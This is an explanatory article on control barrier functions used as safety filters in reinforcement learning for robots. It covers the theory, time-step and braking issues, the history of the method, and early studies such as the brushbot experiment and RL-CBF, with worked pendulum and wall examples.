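# Control barrier functions for safe reinforcement learning on robots, and the GUARD benchmark

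## Control barrier functions and reinforcement learning: the basics

A control barrier function (CBF) is a mathematical test for keeping a machine out of dangerous states. It assigns each state a number, h, that is zero or more where the machine is safe and negative where it is not, and it limits how fast h may fall. Engineers build the test into a safety filter, which checks each command just before the machine carries it out and changes any that would break the limit. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trying actions and seeing what reward they bring. A robot that learns this way can damage itself or hurt someone long before it has learned anything useful, and since about 2017 researchers have been combining CBFs with reinforcement learning to prevent that.

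GUARD is a benchmark (a set of standard test tasks) that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2023. It runs entirely in simulation and contains no control barrier function or hardware experiment, although people sometimes mistake it for a barrier method for physical robots.

### Learning by trial and error

Take a wheeled robot that has to cross a room. Its *state* is its position and speed, together with whatever else affects what happens next. Several times a second a program reads the state, or the part of it that the sensors show, and picks an *action*, say a velocity for the wheels. The robot moves, and the program receives a *reward*, a number that the designer has arranged to be high for progress towards the door and low for hitting the furniture. The rule that maps what the robot observes to an action is the *policy*. Learning means adjusting the policy, usually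 the weights of a neural network, so that the expected sum of rewards grows. Later rewards normally count for a little less, so the quantity to maximize is

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where E stands for the average over many runs and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

At the start, the program has no data on which actions bring reward, and it can get that data only through *exploration*, which means trying actions whose outcomes it cannot predict. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) describes the dilemma that follows. A program that always takes the best action it has found so far can get stuck repeating mediocre actions, while one that explores gives up reward now for the chance of more later, and some of its experiments will be unsafe. Methods that learn without a model of the robot or the room need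 more of these experiments than methods that have one.

The program learns to avoid collisions by receiving a low reward when they happen, so it needs some collisions to learn from. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) note in *CBF-RL* that when collisions are rare, the policy seldom experiences the results of its unsafe actions, and training becomes slow and unstable. Crashes do little harm in a simulator because the robot can simply be reset, and Yang and colleagues trained a walking humanoid on 4,096 simulated copies at once. A laboratory has only one robot or a few, and each fall can break a part and delay work by a day. Training in simulation avoids this damage, but simulated physics differs from real physics, and Guerrier and colleagues argue that this gap is itself a reason to want safety measures in both training and deployment.

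### Why a limit on expected cost is not enough

One response is to write the danger into the learning problem. In *constrained reinforcement learning* the designer defines a cost c beside the reward, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and looks for the policy that earns the most reward while

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

for a chosen limit d. The formal name for such a problem is a constrained Markov decision process.

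The limit applies to an average, so it can allow occasional collisions. If there is no discounting, a collision ends the run, and d is 0.01, a policy that hits the wall at full speed once in every 100 crossings of the room satisfies the constraint, even though it will have about 100 collisions in 10,000 crossings. A smaller d makes collisions rarer. Setting d to zero would rule them out in theory, but a learning algorithm estimates the average from a finite number of runs, and no number of collision-free runs can show that the true probability of a collision is exactly zero. Limiting an average is appropriate for energy use or wear on the gears, but not for driving into a person.

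Guerrier and colleagues class these methods as soft constraints because they do not alter the robot's action while it explores, but aim for a policy that eventually satisfies the limit. In the same scheme, hard constraints act on each action during training, and probabilistic constraints, which bound the chance of a violation, lie in between. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, note that most real applications also need safety during training, such as drones in unknown surroundings and robots near people. A limit on the finished policy's expected cost does not prevent *training-time violations*, which are departures from safety while the policy is still learning.

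### The barrier condition

A barrier applies to each state individually, without averaging. The designer chooses a function h of the state and defines the *safe set* as all states x where h(x) ≥ 0. For the robot in the room, h can be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the robot's radius. (The sign is a convention, and Kushwaha and Biron use the opposite one.) The aim is *forward invariance*, which means that a system that starts in the safe set stays in it.

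The condition that delivers this is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

with α a positive constant, in units of one per second. Deep inside the safe set h is large, so it may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. If the robot uses up the whole allowance at every instant, h decays as h(0)e^(−αt), which gets ever closer to zero and never reaches it. In the general theory α may be any function of h that increases and passes through zero, but most robot work uses a constant.

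A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state, some available action meets this condition. Much of the difficulty in practice comes from requiring that the action be available, as the section on brakes below explains.

*Control Barrier Functions*, a tutorial by Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), describes two further properties. First, h is negative outside the safe set, so the condition forces h to rise there, and if noise or a modelling error pushes the robot out of the set, it heads back in. Second, the condition is, in a sense, no stricter than it has to be. If any controller keeps a closed and bounded safe set invariant, then h meets the condition on that set for some choice of the function α. This result requires h to be smooth and to have a nonzero slope at the edge of the set. It also leaves the choice of α open, and a designer who fixes a constant in advance will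 usually forbid some harmless actions.

### The filter

The condition becomes a filter through a small optimization problem. For most robot models the rate of change of h splits into a part that happens whatever the robot does and a part proportional to the action u. The condition then takes the form a·u ≥ b, where the vector a measures how strongly each component of the action moves h, and b collects everything else. Write u_p for the *proposed action*, the output of the policy. The filter picks the *executed action* u that solves

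minimize ‖u − u_p‖² subject to a·u ≥ b.

This is a quadratic program: the objective is a squared distance and the constraint is linear in u. Solvers handle such problems fast enough to run inside a robot's control loop. With a single constraint and no limits on the action, the filter doesn't even need a solver, because the answer has a closed form:

u = u_p, if a·u_p ≥ b

u = u_p + (b − a·u_p) a / ‖a‖², otherwise.

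A proposed action that already meets the condition is left unchanged, and any other is replaced by the nearest permitted action. A robot that approaches a wall at an angle therefore loses some of its speed towards the wall but keeps all of its speed along it. Yang and colleagues use the closed form because their simulator runs thousands of robots in parallel, and solving a quadratic program for each robot at every step would slow down training. To keep a single constraint when there are many obstacles, they define h as the smallest of the distances to the obstacles and walls, so that only the nearest one constrains the robot.

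### A robot and a wall

Suppose the robot is 0.3 m from a wall and the policy's action is to drive straight at it at 1.0 m/s. Let h be the distance to the wall and α be 2 per second. Driving at speed v makes h fall at rate v, so the condition is −v ≥ −2 × 0.3, or v ≤ 0.6 m/s. The filter therefore cuts the speed from 1.0 to 0.6 m/s. In the closed form, a is −1 and b is −0.6, which gives a correction of −0.4 m/s.

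If the robot holds that speed for 0.1 s, it covers 0.06 m and ends up 0.24 m from the wall. The filter then allows 0.48 m/s, and the next step leaves the robot 0.192 m away. Each step shortens the remaining distance by a fifth. After a second the robot is about 3 cm from the wall and still moving slowly forward.

The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α at 2 per second, a robot driving towards a wall at 1.0 m/s starts to slow down 0.5 m away. At 5 per second, it keeps its speed until 0.2 m. A robot that could stop instantly would not need to slow down early, so the early slowing reduces performance. A larger α reduces this loss but leaves less room for error.

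Now let the robot hold its action for longer before the filter looks again. The speed is 0.6 m/s throughout.

| Time step Δt | 1 − αΔt | Distance to the wall after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 0.98 | 0.294 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.8 | 0.24 m |
| 0.5 s | 0 | 0 m |
| 1 s | −1 | −0.3 m |

With a one-second step, the robot would end up 0.3 m past the wall, even though the executed action met the condition when the filter checked it. The condition constrains a rate and must hold at every instant. Halfway through that second, the robot reaches the wall and should stop, but it keeps moving at the speed that was safe half a second earlier. The guarantee therefore depends on the time step, and in this example it fails when αΔt exceeds 1.

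### Repairing the guarantee for real time steps

Every digital controller holds its action between updates, so this is a problem for all barrier filters on robots. One remedy is to state the condition for steps from the beginning. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried the theory over to discrete time with a walking robot in mind. A common form of the discrete-time condition is

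h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ ρ h(xₖ), with ρ between 0 and 1,

so that after k steps h is still at least ρᵏ times its starting value. At the wall, with ρ at 0.8, the condition allows 0.6 m/s for a step of 0.1 s and only 0.06 m/s for a step of 1 s. The time step is now inside the test.

The discrete-time condition makes the optimization problem harder. The next state can depend on the action in a complicated way, and h of the next state can be more complicated still. Agrawal and Sreenath therefore had to solve a nonlinear program, whereas the continuous-time filter needs only a quadratic one. Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025) explain in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* that the problem is nonconvex unless h is concave, which makes it hard to compute safe actions in real time. Distance to a round obstacle causes this difficulty, unlike distance to a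 flat wall, because the permitted next positions are everything outside a disc, which is a nonconvex set.

Researchers who train policies in simulation mostly take the shortcut of applying the continuous-time filter with a short time step. Yang and colleagues justify this for the simplest case, a robot whose action is its velocity. If 0 ≤ 1 − αΔt < 1, then h after k steps is at least (1 − αΔt)ᵏ times its starting value, minus an error term that goes to zero as the step does. For a flat wall the error term is zero, and the bound is the one calculated in the table. Their simulator used steps of 0.005 s, so an α of 2 gives αΔt = 0.01, far below the limit of 1.

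A guarantee at the sampled moments does not cover the time between them. If the wall is replaced with a post 0.2 m thick, whose near side is 0.3 m away, a robot driving at 0.6 m/s for one second ends 0.1 m beyond the post. The distance is positive before and after the step, and the discrete-time condition holds with ρ at 0.2, even though the robot has gone through the post.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, close this gap with safety margins. One of their conditions takes the continuous-time test and subtracts the largest error that can build up while the action stays fixed. For the wall robot, with a top speed of 1.0 m/s and a step of 0.1 s, that margin is 0.2 m/s, so the filter would allow 0.4 m/s instead of the 0.6 m/s allowed by the plain test. With a step of 1 s, the same formula requires the robot to retreat at 1.4 m/s, which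 is faster than it can go. Another of their conditions starts from the discrete-time test and needs a margin only for the curvature of h during the step. They prove that this margin is never more than half as large as the first. In the wall example, h has no curvature, so the condition only requires that the robot not cover more than the remaining distance in one step. In their simulations of a wheeled vehicle and a turning spacecraft, the machines reached the goal under the new conditions in cases where they could not under the older, more cautious margins.

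*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares the barrier function h before and after a step and adds a margin that grows with the sampling period, which also ensures safety between samples. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) allows small violations instead. If sampling is fast enough, the error from holding the action stays small and a slightly enlarged version of the safe set remains invariant. Delays also weaken the safety guarantee, since the continuous-time condition relies on an input that the controller computes and applies continuously, as *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out. Sensing errors weaken it too, because they give the filter a wrong value of h.

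### Brakes, and models simpler than the robot

The example so far assumes that the robot near the wall can change velocity instantly, which no real robot can do. If its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s every second, it needs 0.5 m to stop from 1.0 m/s. At 0.3 m from the wall and moving toward it at that speed, the robot cannot avoid a collision, even though the distance and h are both still positive. Distance alone is therefore not a control barrier function for this robot, because in some states no available action meets the condition.

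The solution is to include braking distance in h. The 2019 tutorial by Ames and colleagues does this for a lane-keeping car by subtracting v²/(2a) from the remaining distance, where v is the sideways speed and a is the maximum sideways acceleration. In the wall example, the same formula gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which correctly places the robot outside the safe set. A filter with this h would have started braking earlier. The tutorial also gives another method for cases where the action directly affects the second derivative of h but not the first, as is usual when motors produce forces and the constraint concerns position. This method places a condition on the second derivative, with coefficients that the designer chooses much as they would tune any feedback loop.

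For a humanoid with dozens of joints, finding an h that accounts for every motor limit is usually impractical. Researchers usually use a *reduced-order model* instead, a simple model that represents the full dynamics with a few quantities. For obstacle avoidance, Yang and colleagues treat their humanoid as a point on the floor that moves at whatever velocity the filter picks, as in the example of the robot at the wall. The mathematical guarantee applies to this point, and experiments are needed to test whether the robot's legs produce the chosen velocity accurately enough for it to apply to the robot too.

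### Where the theory came from

The oldest result is Mitio Nagumo's 1942 theorem that, for a system without a controller, the set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the set's edge, where h is zero. Because the condition applies only at the edge, a controller based on it alone would let the robot move at full speed until it touched the wall, then require it to stop instantly. Such control laws are discontinuous and tend to chatter.

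In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates, functions that prove that a system never reaches an unsafe region. The word "barrier" comes from optimization, where such functions keep a search away from forbidden areas. A certificate only checks a system that already has a controller. In 2007 Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer added the choice of action and introduced the name "control barrier function", but their condition in effect required that everywhere in the safe set, some action keeps h from falling. In the wall example, this would mean that the robot may never move closer to the wall, however far away it is.

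Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada loosened this in their 2014 paper *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*. They used a function B that grows without limit towards the edge of the safe set, and let B rise as long as it rose more and more slowly on the way there. They put this condition into a quadratic program together with a performance goal. Their example was a car that should hold a chosen speed and also keep its distance from the car in front, by the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour. The distance rule was a hard constraint. The speed goal was a soft one, which the program could relax at a penalty, so a solution existed even when the two conflicted.

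*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016), the journal version, appeared in print in 2017 and contains the condition that nearly all later work uses, dh/dt ≥ −α(h). A function that goes to zero at the edge of the safe set is easier for an embedded computer to handle than one that goes to infinity, and it is still meaningful outside the set. For cruise control, the barrier is h = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap in metres and v is the following car's speed in metres per second. In one simulation, the car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind another doing 10 m/s, with a desired speed of 22 m/s. It reaches the desired speed when there is room and otherwise slows to the leader's speed, and h stays positive. It also brakes and accelerates harder than a passenger would like, because the first quadratic program doesn't limit the wheel force.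 Adding a limit required a new form of h that accounts for the available braking, for the same reason as in the wall example. These results were all simulations and none involved learning, but the program can take its proposed action from any source, including a neural network in mid-training.

### What "hardware" can mean

Papers that combine barriers with reinforcement learning often report results "on hardware", and the phrase covers three quite different claims.

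The strongest claim for a method that promises safe learning is that the policy was *trained on the robot*. Every violation during training then happened on a physical machine, so the number of violations is the figure to look for. This claim is also the hardest to support, because the algorithms need so many trials.

*Sim-to-real transfer*, in which the policy trains in simulation and then runs on the physical robot, is far more common. Yang and colleagues filtered the actions of a simulated humanoid throughout its training, then ran the policy on a real one, a Unitree G1, without the filter. The robot walked around obstacles and climbed stairs. Those trials tested only the finished policy, so they are no evidence that a physical robot could have learned safely that way. Without the filter, the barrier condition also no longer guarantees that any individual action is safe.

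A paper may also mean that a filter ran on the robot *at run time*, after training or with no training at all. The 2019 tutorial by Ames and colleagues describes a case with no training, from 2018 work by Thomas Gurriet and others. They rebuilt a Ninebot Segway, a two-wheeled machine that falls over when left alone, and set the filter to keep it within 15 degrees of upright. To find a safe set that respected the motor's voltage limit, they computed which states were recoverable on a grid of 75 × 75 × 75 points, then fitted a polynomial h to the result. The filter took 0.4 ms on average on a small onboard computer. When an ordinary, hand-designed controller commanded lean angles beyond the limit, the Segway stayed within it only with the filter on. It also needed the filter to stay upright after a kick.

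## 2017 to 2019: the first learning controllers kept safe by a barrier

A barrier filter needs a model of the robot to predict which actions will keep h from falling too fast. If the model has the wrong weight or leaves out the wind, the predictions are wrong. In the previous section's cruise control and Segway examples, engineers had written the model in advance. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups had the robot learn the missing part of its model from data, and made the filter allow for the remaining error.

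Two of these studies came from Magnus Egerstedt's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. One was about a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, and the other was about a small vibrating robot called a brushbot. A third study, from Caltech and the University of Michigan, added a barrier to deep reinforcement learning. Only the brushbot study had a physical robot learn a task from rewards. The quadrotor paper reports only simulations, although its first author later flew a real drone for a dissertation.

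### Error bars for an unknown force

Suppose the model of a drone leaves out the wind. The drone's sensors measure its acceleration, and subtracting the acceleration that the model predicts leaves the model's error, d, at that state. The filter also needs the error at states that the drone has not yet visited. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical method that estimates it there and attaches a standard deviation to the estimate. It relies on a kernel k(s, s′), a formula for how closely the errors at two states go together. Given a list y of measured errors, the estimate μ and the variance σ² at a new state s are

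μ(s) = kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k

where K holds the kernel values between the measured states, the vector k holds those between the measured states and s, and σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise.

Suppose the drone has taken a single, noise-free measurement of the error, 2 m/s², and the standard deviation beforehand was 1 m/s². At a nearby state, where the kernel value is 0.9, the formulas give an estimate of 1.8 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.44 m/s². At a distant state, where the kernel value is 0.1, the estimate is 0.2 m/s² and the standard deviation is still almost 1 m/s², so the drone has learned almost nothing about that state.

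The bound that goes into the filter is

μ(s) − βσ(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ μ(s) + βσ(s)

which holds with a probability of about 95% for β = 2 and 99.7% for β = 3, if the kernel suits the true error.

Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, had already used such estimates to keep a learning system safe, and tested their method on a simulated cart-pole and a real quadrotor. They used reachability analysis, which computes the set of states from which a controller can still avoid danger, rather than a barrier function. Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, put the Gaussian process into a barrier condition, which avoids computing that set explicitly. In the form a·u ≥ b from the previous section, the estimate μ shifts b, and the error bar raises b by βσ times the slope of h.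 The filter is therefore strict where the drone has little data and relaxes as the drone collects more.

### A drone that learns how fast it may fly

Wang and colleagues start from a small safe set known to be valid. Their program finds the state in this set where σ is largest and sends the drone there with an ordinary controller, whose commands pass through the filter. It then measures the error and updates the Gaussian process. With smaller error bars, more states pass the barrier test, so the program can enlarge the safe set. It repeats the loop until the set stops growing.

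There are infinitely many states, so they can't all be tested. Wang and colleagues assume a limit on how quickly h and its rate of change can vary across states, so if a state passes with a margin, nearby states pass too. The larger the margin, the further away the next test point can be.

The simulated drone weighed 1.4 times the value in its model, and a constant wind pushed it with a tenth of the force of gravity. Its propellers could not push downwards. The drone had to stay in an egg-shaped region 0.8 m wide and 1.2 m high while flying up and down, and it learned how fast it could safely do so. The barrier function contained a term −w·ż², where ż is the vertical speed, which limited that speed to 1/√w at the centre of the region. Learning reduced w from 6.3 to 0.6, raising the limit from 0.4 to 1.3 m/s, and Wang and colleagues report that the drone never left the safe set while learning.

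A Gaussian process slows down as data accumulate, because the time needed to invert the matrix K grows with the cube of the number of measurements. For a simulated flight along a set path, Wang and colleagues kept 300 measurements, adding the most relevant new one at each step and dropping the least relevant. Each prediction then took less than 20 ms, and the drone followed the path much more closely than without the learned correction. The drone learned its own dynamics, but this is not reinforcement learning, because there is no reward and no policy to improve.

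The physical flight is described in Wang's dissertation, *Multi-Robot Coordination and Safe Learning Using Barrier Certificates* (2018). A Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized drone, flew through the ring of a bladeless Dyson fan and hovered in the wind behind it while a faster variant of the Gaussian process learned the effect of the wind. The drone did not crash, although its motors were weak compared with the wind. Wang plots about 350 time steps of flight data and gives no duration. However, the drone stayed off the fan because Wang had built a corridor into the planned path. The dissertation's example of a growing safe set repeats the simulated one, including the values 6.3 and 0.6. The flight is evidence that a small drone can learn a wind model in real time, but it did not test whether a barrier keeps a physical drone safe while the model is still poor.

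### Five minutes of learning on a brushbot

In *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation*, Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (2018) used a brushbot, a robot that creeps forward on two brushes shaken by two motors and cannot reverse. They chose it because its motion depends on the wear of the brushes and on the floor, and nobody had a simulator for it. They gave the robot no model, no earlier data and no starting policy, and had it learn to drive to the centre of an arena without leaving a square that ran from −1.2 to 1.2 in both coordinates.

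The filter used the discrete-time condition of the previous section and let h shrink by at most a tenth per step. Each side of the square had its own barrier function, the distance to that side minus 0.1 times the angle between the robot's heading and the direction straight back into the square. A robot that faces a side head-on is therefore treated as 0.31 closer to it than it is. The angle term leaves the robot room to turn, as the braking distance left the car room to stop, because a robot that can only go forward has to start turning before it reaches the edge.

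To filter an action, the program needs a model of the part of the robot's motion that is proportional to the action. Ohnishi and colleagues had the program learn this part, the part that doesn't depend on the action, and a leftover term for everything else. They used a method that pushes unneeded terms to zero, and after 1,000 steps the leftover term was almost zero.

For 300 seconds the robot took a random action every 0.3 seconds from the set the filter allowed, while cameras tracked its position. The program updated the model and the estimated value of each action throughout, and the policy every 50 seconds. Learning then stopped, and the policy brought the robot to the centre in 16 steps, just under five seconds. A sweeper pushed the robot away six times during the trial, and the trajectories Ohnishi and colleagues show afterwards lead back to the centre.

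The robot stayed inside the square "most of the time" during exploration. Ohnishi and colleagues acknowledge some violations but don't give a count, and they say the robot came back before any violation grew large. When the filter left the robot stuck, the program deliberately overrode the barrier condition to turn it inwards.

A robot that starts without a model can't avoid every violation, so Ohnishi and colleagues prove only that, after a violation, the state returns to the safe set as the model improves. The proof assumes that every update brings the model closer to the truth and that, at every step, some action satisfies the barrier condition under the current estimate. They call the second assumption "somewhat restrictive" but think it reasonable if the first estimate is not far off.

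They also tested recovery on a simulated drone that moved only up and down. After 20 seconds, they made its thrust five times as strong. The drone with their adaptive model settled back into the safe region, while one with a Gaussian process approached it only slowly. A plain Gaussian process gives old measurements as much weight as new ones, which is a disadvantage when the drone has changed.

A simplified model made it possible to do reinforcement learning on the robot in five minutes, which is very short. The model assumed that the robot's movement across the floor depended only on its heading and motor speeds, and that its turning depended only on the motor speeds. Ohnishi and colleagues say that needing such simplifications may be an inherent limit of the method. The experiment could also tolerate violations that would be unacceptable with a heavier robot, because a brushbot that strays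 over a line does no damage.

*Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) applied barriers with learned models to another physical machine, a Segway, and reports tests in simulation and in the laboratory. Its method estimates only how the model's errors affect the change in the barrier function h, instead of learning the whole dynamics. It improves the model by supervised learning over repeated trials, with no reward to maximize.

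### RL-CBF

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined a barrier with deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network. They described their method, RL-CBF, as the first to combine control barrier functions with model-free reinforcement learning for safety throughout training. They said the two Georgia Tech studies did not address exploration and performance. This is true of the quadrotor study, but in the other study the brushbot did improve a policy from rewards.

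RL-CBF describes the robot by

s′ = f(s) + g(s)u + d(s)

where s is the current state, s′ the next one and u the action. The functions f and g come from a nominal model, the designer's best guess, which may be poor. The error d is unknown, and a Gaussian process estimates it from roughly the latest 1,000 measurements, with an update after each round of training.

The barrier is *affine*, meaning it has the form h(s) = p·s + q, where p is a fixed vector and q is a fixed number. The distance to a flat wall is an example. With an affine h and the model above, h of the next state is linear in the action, so the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, whereas Agrawal and Sreenath's discrete-time filter needed a nonlinear one. The designer can combine several affine barriers, but the region they enclose is always convex with flat sides, like an empty room, so they cannot describe a room with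 a table in the middle.

Let u_p be the proposed action and Δu the filter's correction, so that the robot executes u_p + Δu. At each step the filter solves

minimize ‖Δu‖ + Kε

subject to p·( f(s) + g(s)(u_p + Δu) + μ(s) ) − β|p|·σ(s) + q ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε

together with the motor limits on u_p + Δu. Here |p| is p with every component made positive. The left side of the constraint is the lowest value that h can have after the step if d lies within its error bars. The right side allows h to lose at most a fraction η of its value, apart from the *slack* ε.

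The slack allows for states in which no available action meets the condition. Without it, the program would have no solution there, and the robot would have no action to execute. The weight K is very large, for instance 10¹², so the filter uses slack only in those states, and as little as possible.

### One step of a pendulum

One of the test problems in the paper is a pendulum that a motor at the pivot has to hold upright. Its angle θ, measured from the vertical, must stay between −1 and 1 rad. The true pendulum has a mass m of 1 kg and a length l of 1 m, and the nominal model puts both 40% too high. If θ̇ is the angular velocity and δt the time step, the next angle is

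θ′ = θ + θ̇δt + ( (3g/2l) sin θ + 3u/(ml²) ) δt²

where g is now the acceleration of gravity and u the motor's torque, which can be at most 15 N·m in either direction.

Take θ = 0.9, θ̇ = 1 rad/s, δt = 0.05 s and η = 0.5, and leave out the Gaussian process for the moment. The barrier for the upper limit is h = 1 − θ = 0.1. It may at most halve, so the next angle may be no more than 0.95. The pendulum's velocity alone carries it from 0.9 to exactly 0.95, which means that the torque has to cancel gravity:

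u ≤ −½ m g l sin θ

This gives −3.84 N·m with the true mass and length and −7.53 N·m with the nominal values, a factor of 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. The filter with the wrong model therefore applies nearly twice the torque needed, and the true pendulum ends at 0.922 rad.

A model that is too heavy is not always cautious. If the same pendulum is at rest at 0.9 rad, the condition allows some torque towards the edge, but the limit computed from the nominal model is far too high.

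| Angular velocity at 0.9 rad | Largest torque allowed, true model | Largest torque allowed, nominal model | True pendulum's next angle at the nominal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | −3.84 N·m | −7.53 N·m | 0.922 rad |
| 0 rad/s | 2.82 N·m | 10.76 N·m | 1.010 rad |

In the second case, the filter would allow a torque that takes the pendulum out of the safe set in one step. *Safe Adaptive Control With Vanishing Conservativeness for Robotic Systems With Unknown Dynamics* makes the more general point that barrier filtering with poor parameter estimates can be unsafe or overly conservative.

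The error bars protect against the reckless case but make the cautious one worse. Suppose that σ for the next angle is 0.01 rad and β is 2. At 1 rad/s the filter must then aim for 0.93 rad instead of 0.95, which takes −14.8 N·m under the nominal model, almost the motor's full torque. With slightly more uncertainty, no available torque would satisfy the constraint, and the filter would have to use slack. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (2023) later addressed this problem, in which a learner initially knows too little for any action to pass the test, and tried its solution on a simulated quadrotor.

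### Adding past corrections to the policy

The filter as described so far corrects each dangerous action, but the learning algorithm adjusts the policy without taking those corrections into account. Suppose the policy outputs a torque of +5 in the moving pendulum's state, and the filter, which by now has an accurate model, allows at most −3.84. The filter adds −8.84. In the next round the policy has changed a little and outputs +4.8, so the filter adds −8.64. The algorithm is still searching among dangerous actions, and the reward it learns from comes from the corrected action rather than the policy's own.

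Cheng and colleagues therefore add the earlier corrections to the policy. In training round k the proposed action is

u_p = (output of the policy network) + (sum of the corrections from rounds 0 to k − 1)

and the filter corrects this sum if it is still unsafe. In the example, the next proposal is 4.8 − 8.84 = −4.04, which passes without any change. Each round of learning now starts from the actions that the robot executed in the last one, and the filter has less and less to do. Later researchers gave several other answers to the question of which action a filtered robot should learn from.

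Computing the sum exactly would require storing the policy network from every earlier round and solving a quadratic program for each. Cheng and colleagues instead train one extra network to approximate the sum, using corrections recorded in the previous round. The robot then runs two networks and solves one quadratic program at each step.

### What the theorem guarantees

The safety theorem covers two cases. If the filter can meet the condition without slack at every state in the safe set, the set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the probability that d lies outside its error bars. If the filter sometimes needs slack, let ε be the most it needs at any state in the safe set. The system then stays in the larger set where h ≥ −ε/η with the same probability, provided that no state in this larger set needs more slack than ε.

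The proof of the second part is short. With slack, the filter ensures that h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε. Adding ε/η to both sides gives

h(s′) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η)( h(s) + ε/η )

which is the ordinary barrier condition for the function h + ε/η. With ε at 0.01 and η at 0.5, the system may go at most 0.02 beyond the edge, measured in h.

All of this depends on starting with a valid safe set, which the pendulum example lacks because it limits the angle but not the speed. At 0.9 rad and 4 rad/s, even the full torque of −15 N·m leaves the true pendulum at 1.016 rad after one step, outside the limit. As with the robot with weak brakes, h is positive but the controller can't keep the system safe. Faster states need still more slack, so unless something else limits the speed, ε has no maximum and the theorem's second case doesn't apply either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a valid set and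 that computing one is hard, and they leave learning one to future work, a problem researchers took up from 2021.

Another weakness of RL-CBF is that its error term d depends only on the state, although a wrong mass or length also changes the effect of a given torque. For the pendulum at 0.9 rad, the nominal model's error in the next angle is about 0.008 + 0.005u rad. This is negative for a strong inward push and positive for a strong outward one, so no function of the state alone can be right for both. RL-CBF takes g, the effect of the action, as given, whereas the brushbot's program learned it from data.

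The theorem also treats 95% as the probability that a whole run is safe, but an error bar of two standard deviations covers 95% of single predictions. If the errors at different steps were independent, the chance that 100 predictions all stay within their bars would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. They are not independent, because neighbouring states have similar errors. A prediction outside its bar also leads to an exit from the safe set only if it errs in the dangerous direction by more than the remaining distance to the boundary. The true probability of a safe run could therefore be well above 95% or well below it. Calculating it for a whole run would require an error bound that holds at all states at once.

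The theorem also has a part about reward, for the case where the learning algorithm is TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which keeps each new policy close to the last. If J is the expected discounted reward, then

J(proposed, round k) ≥ J(executed, round k − 1) − 2λγδ_π/(1 − γ)²

where δ_π limits how far the policy may move in one update, and λ is the largest average advantage, at any state, of the new actions over the old. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 the factor in front of λδ_π is 19,800, so the bound allows a large drop in reward unless the updates are tiny.

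More importantly, the left side of the bound describes the actions proposed before the filter's latest correction, not the actions the robot executes. Cheng and colleagues say this correction quickly shrinks to zero. They also acknowledge that the bound may not hold when a network imitates the sum of past corrections, which is how they ran the method in practice. The safety result still holds with this approximation because the final quadratic program checks whatever action it receives.

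### The pendulum and the cars

Cheng and colleagues ran TRPO and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) with and without the barrier. DDPG trains an extra network to estimate how good each action is and adjusts the policy towards better ones. On the pendulum, both algorithms left the safe set often and by a wide margin when learning without the barrier. With the barrier, neither left it during training, despite the 40% errors in mass and length.

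In a representative run, the pendulum under the first policy moved to the edge of the safe set and stayed there, because the untrained policy pushed it outwards and the filter applied only the minimum correction needed to keep it inside. Under the last policy, the pendulum quickly reached the upright position and the filter's correction was zero.

The other test was a line of five cars in congested traffic. The program controlled the acceleration of the fourth car and had to save fuel. The barrier required a gap of at least 2 m between the cars, while the reward penalized gaps under 3 m. The nominal model ignored drag, which at 20 m/s slows the simulated car by 2 m/s², and it was inaccurate about the drivers in front and behind. Every car's acceleration also contained random noise. No gap fell below 2 m in any training run with the barrier, whereas almost all runs without it had collisions,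 even late in training.

The barrier versions also learned faster. On the pendulum, both came close to the best possible reward within a few rounds, while plain TRPO and DDPG did so only sometimes and more slowly. In traffic, TRPO did better with the barrier than without. DDPG found no good policy either way, though the filter kept its bad policies from causing a crash. The barrier versions had a nominal model and a Gaussian process, which the plain algorithms lacked, and no experiment tested a filter that only compensates, without adding past corrections to the policy. The results therefore don't show how much of the faster learning came from adding those corrections and how much came from having a filter and a model at all.

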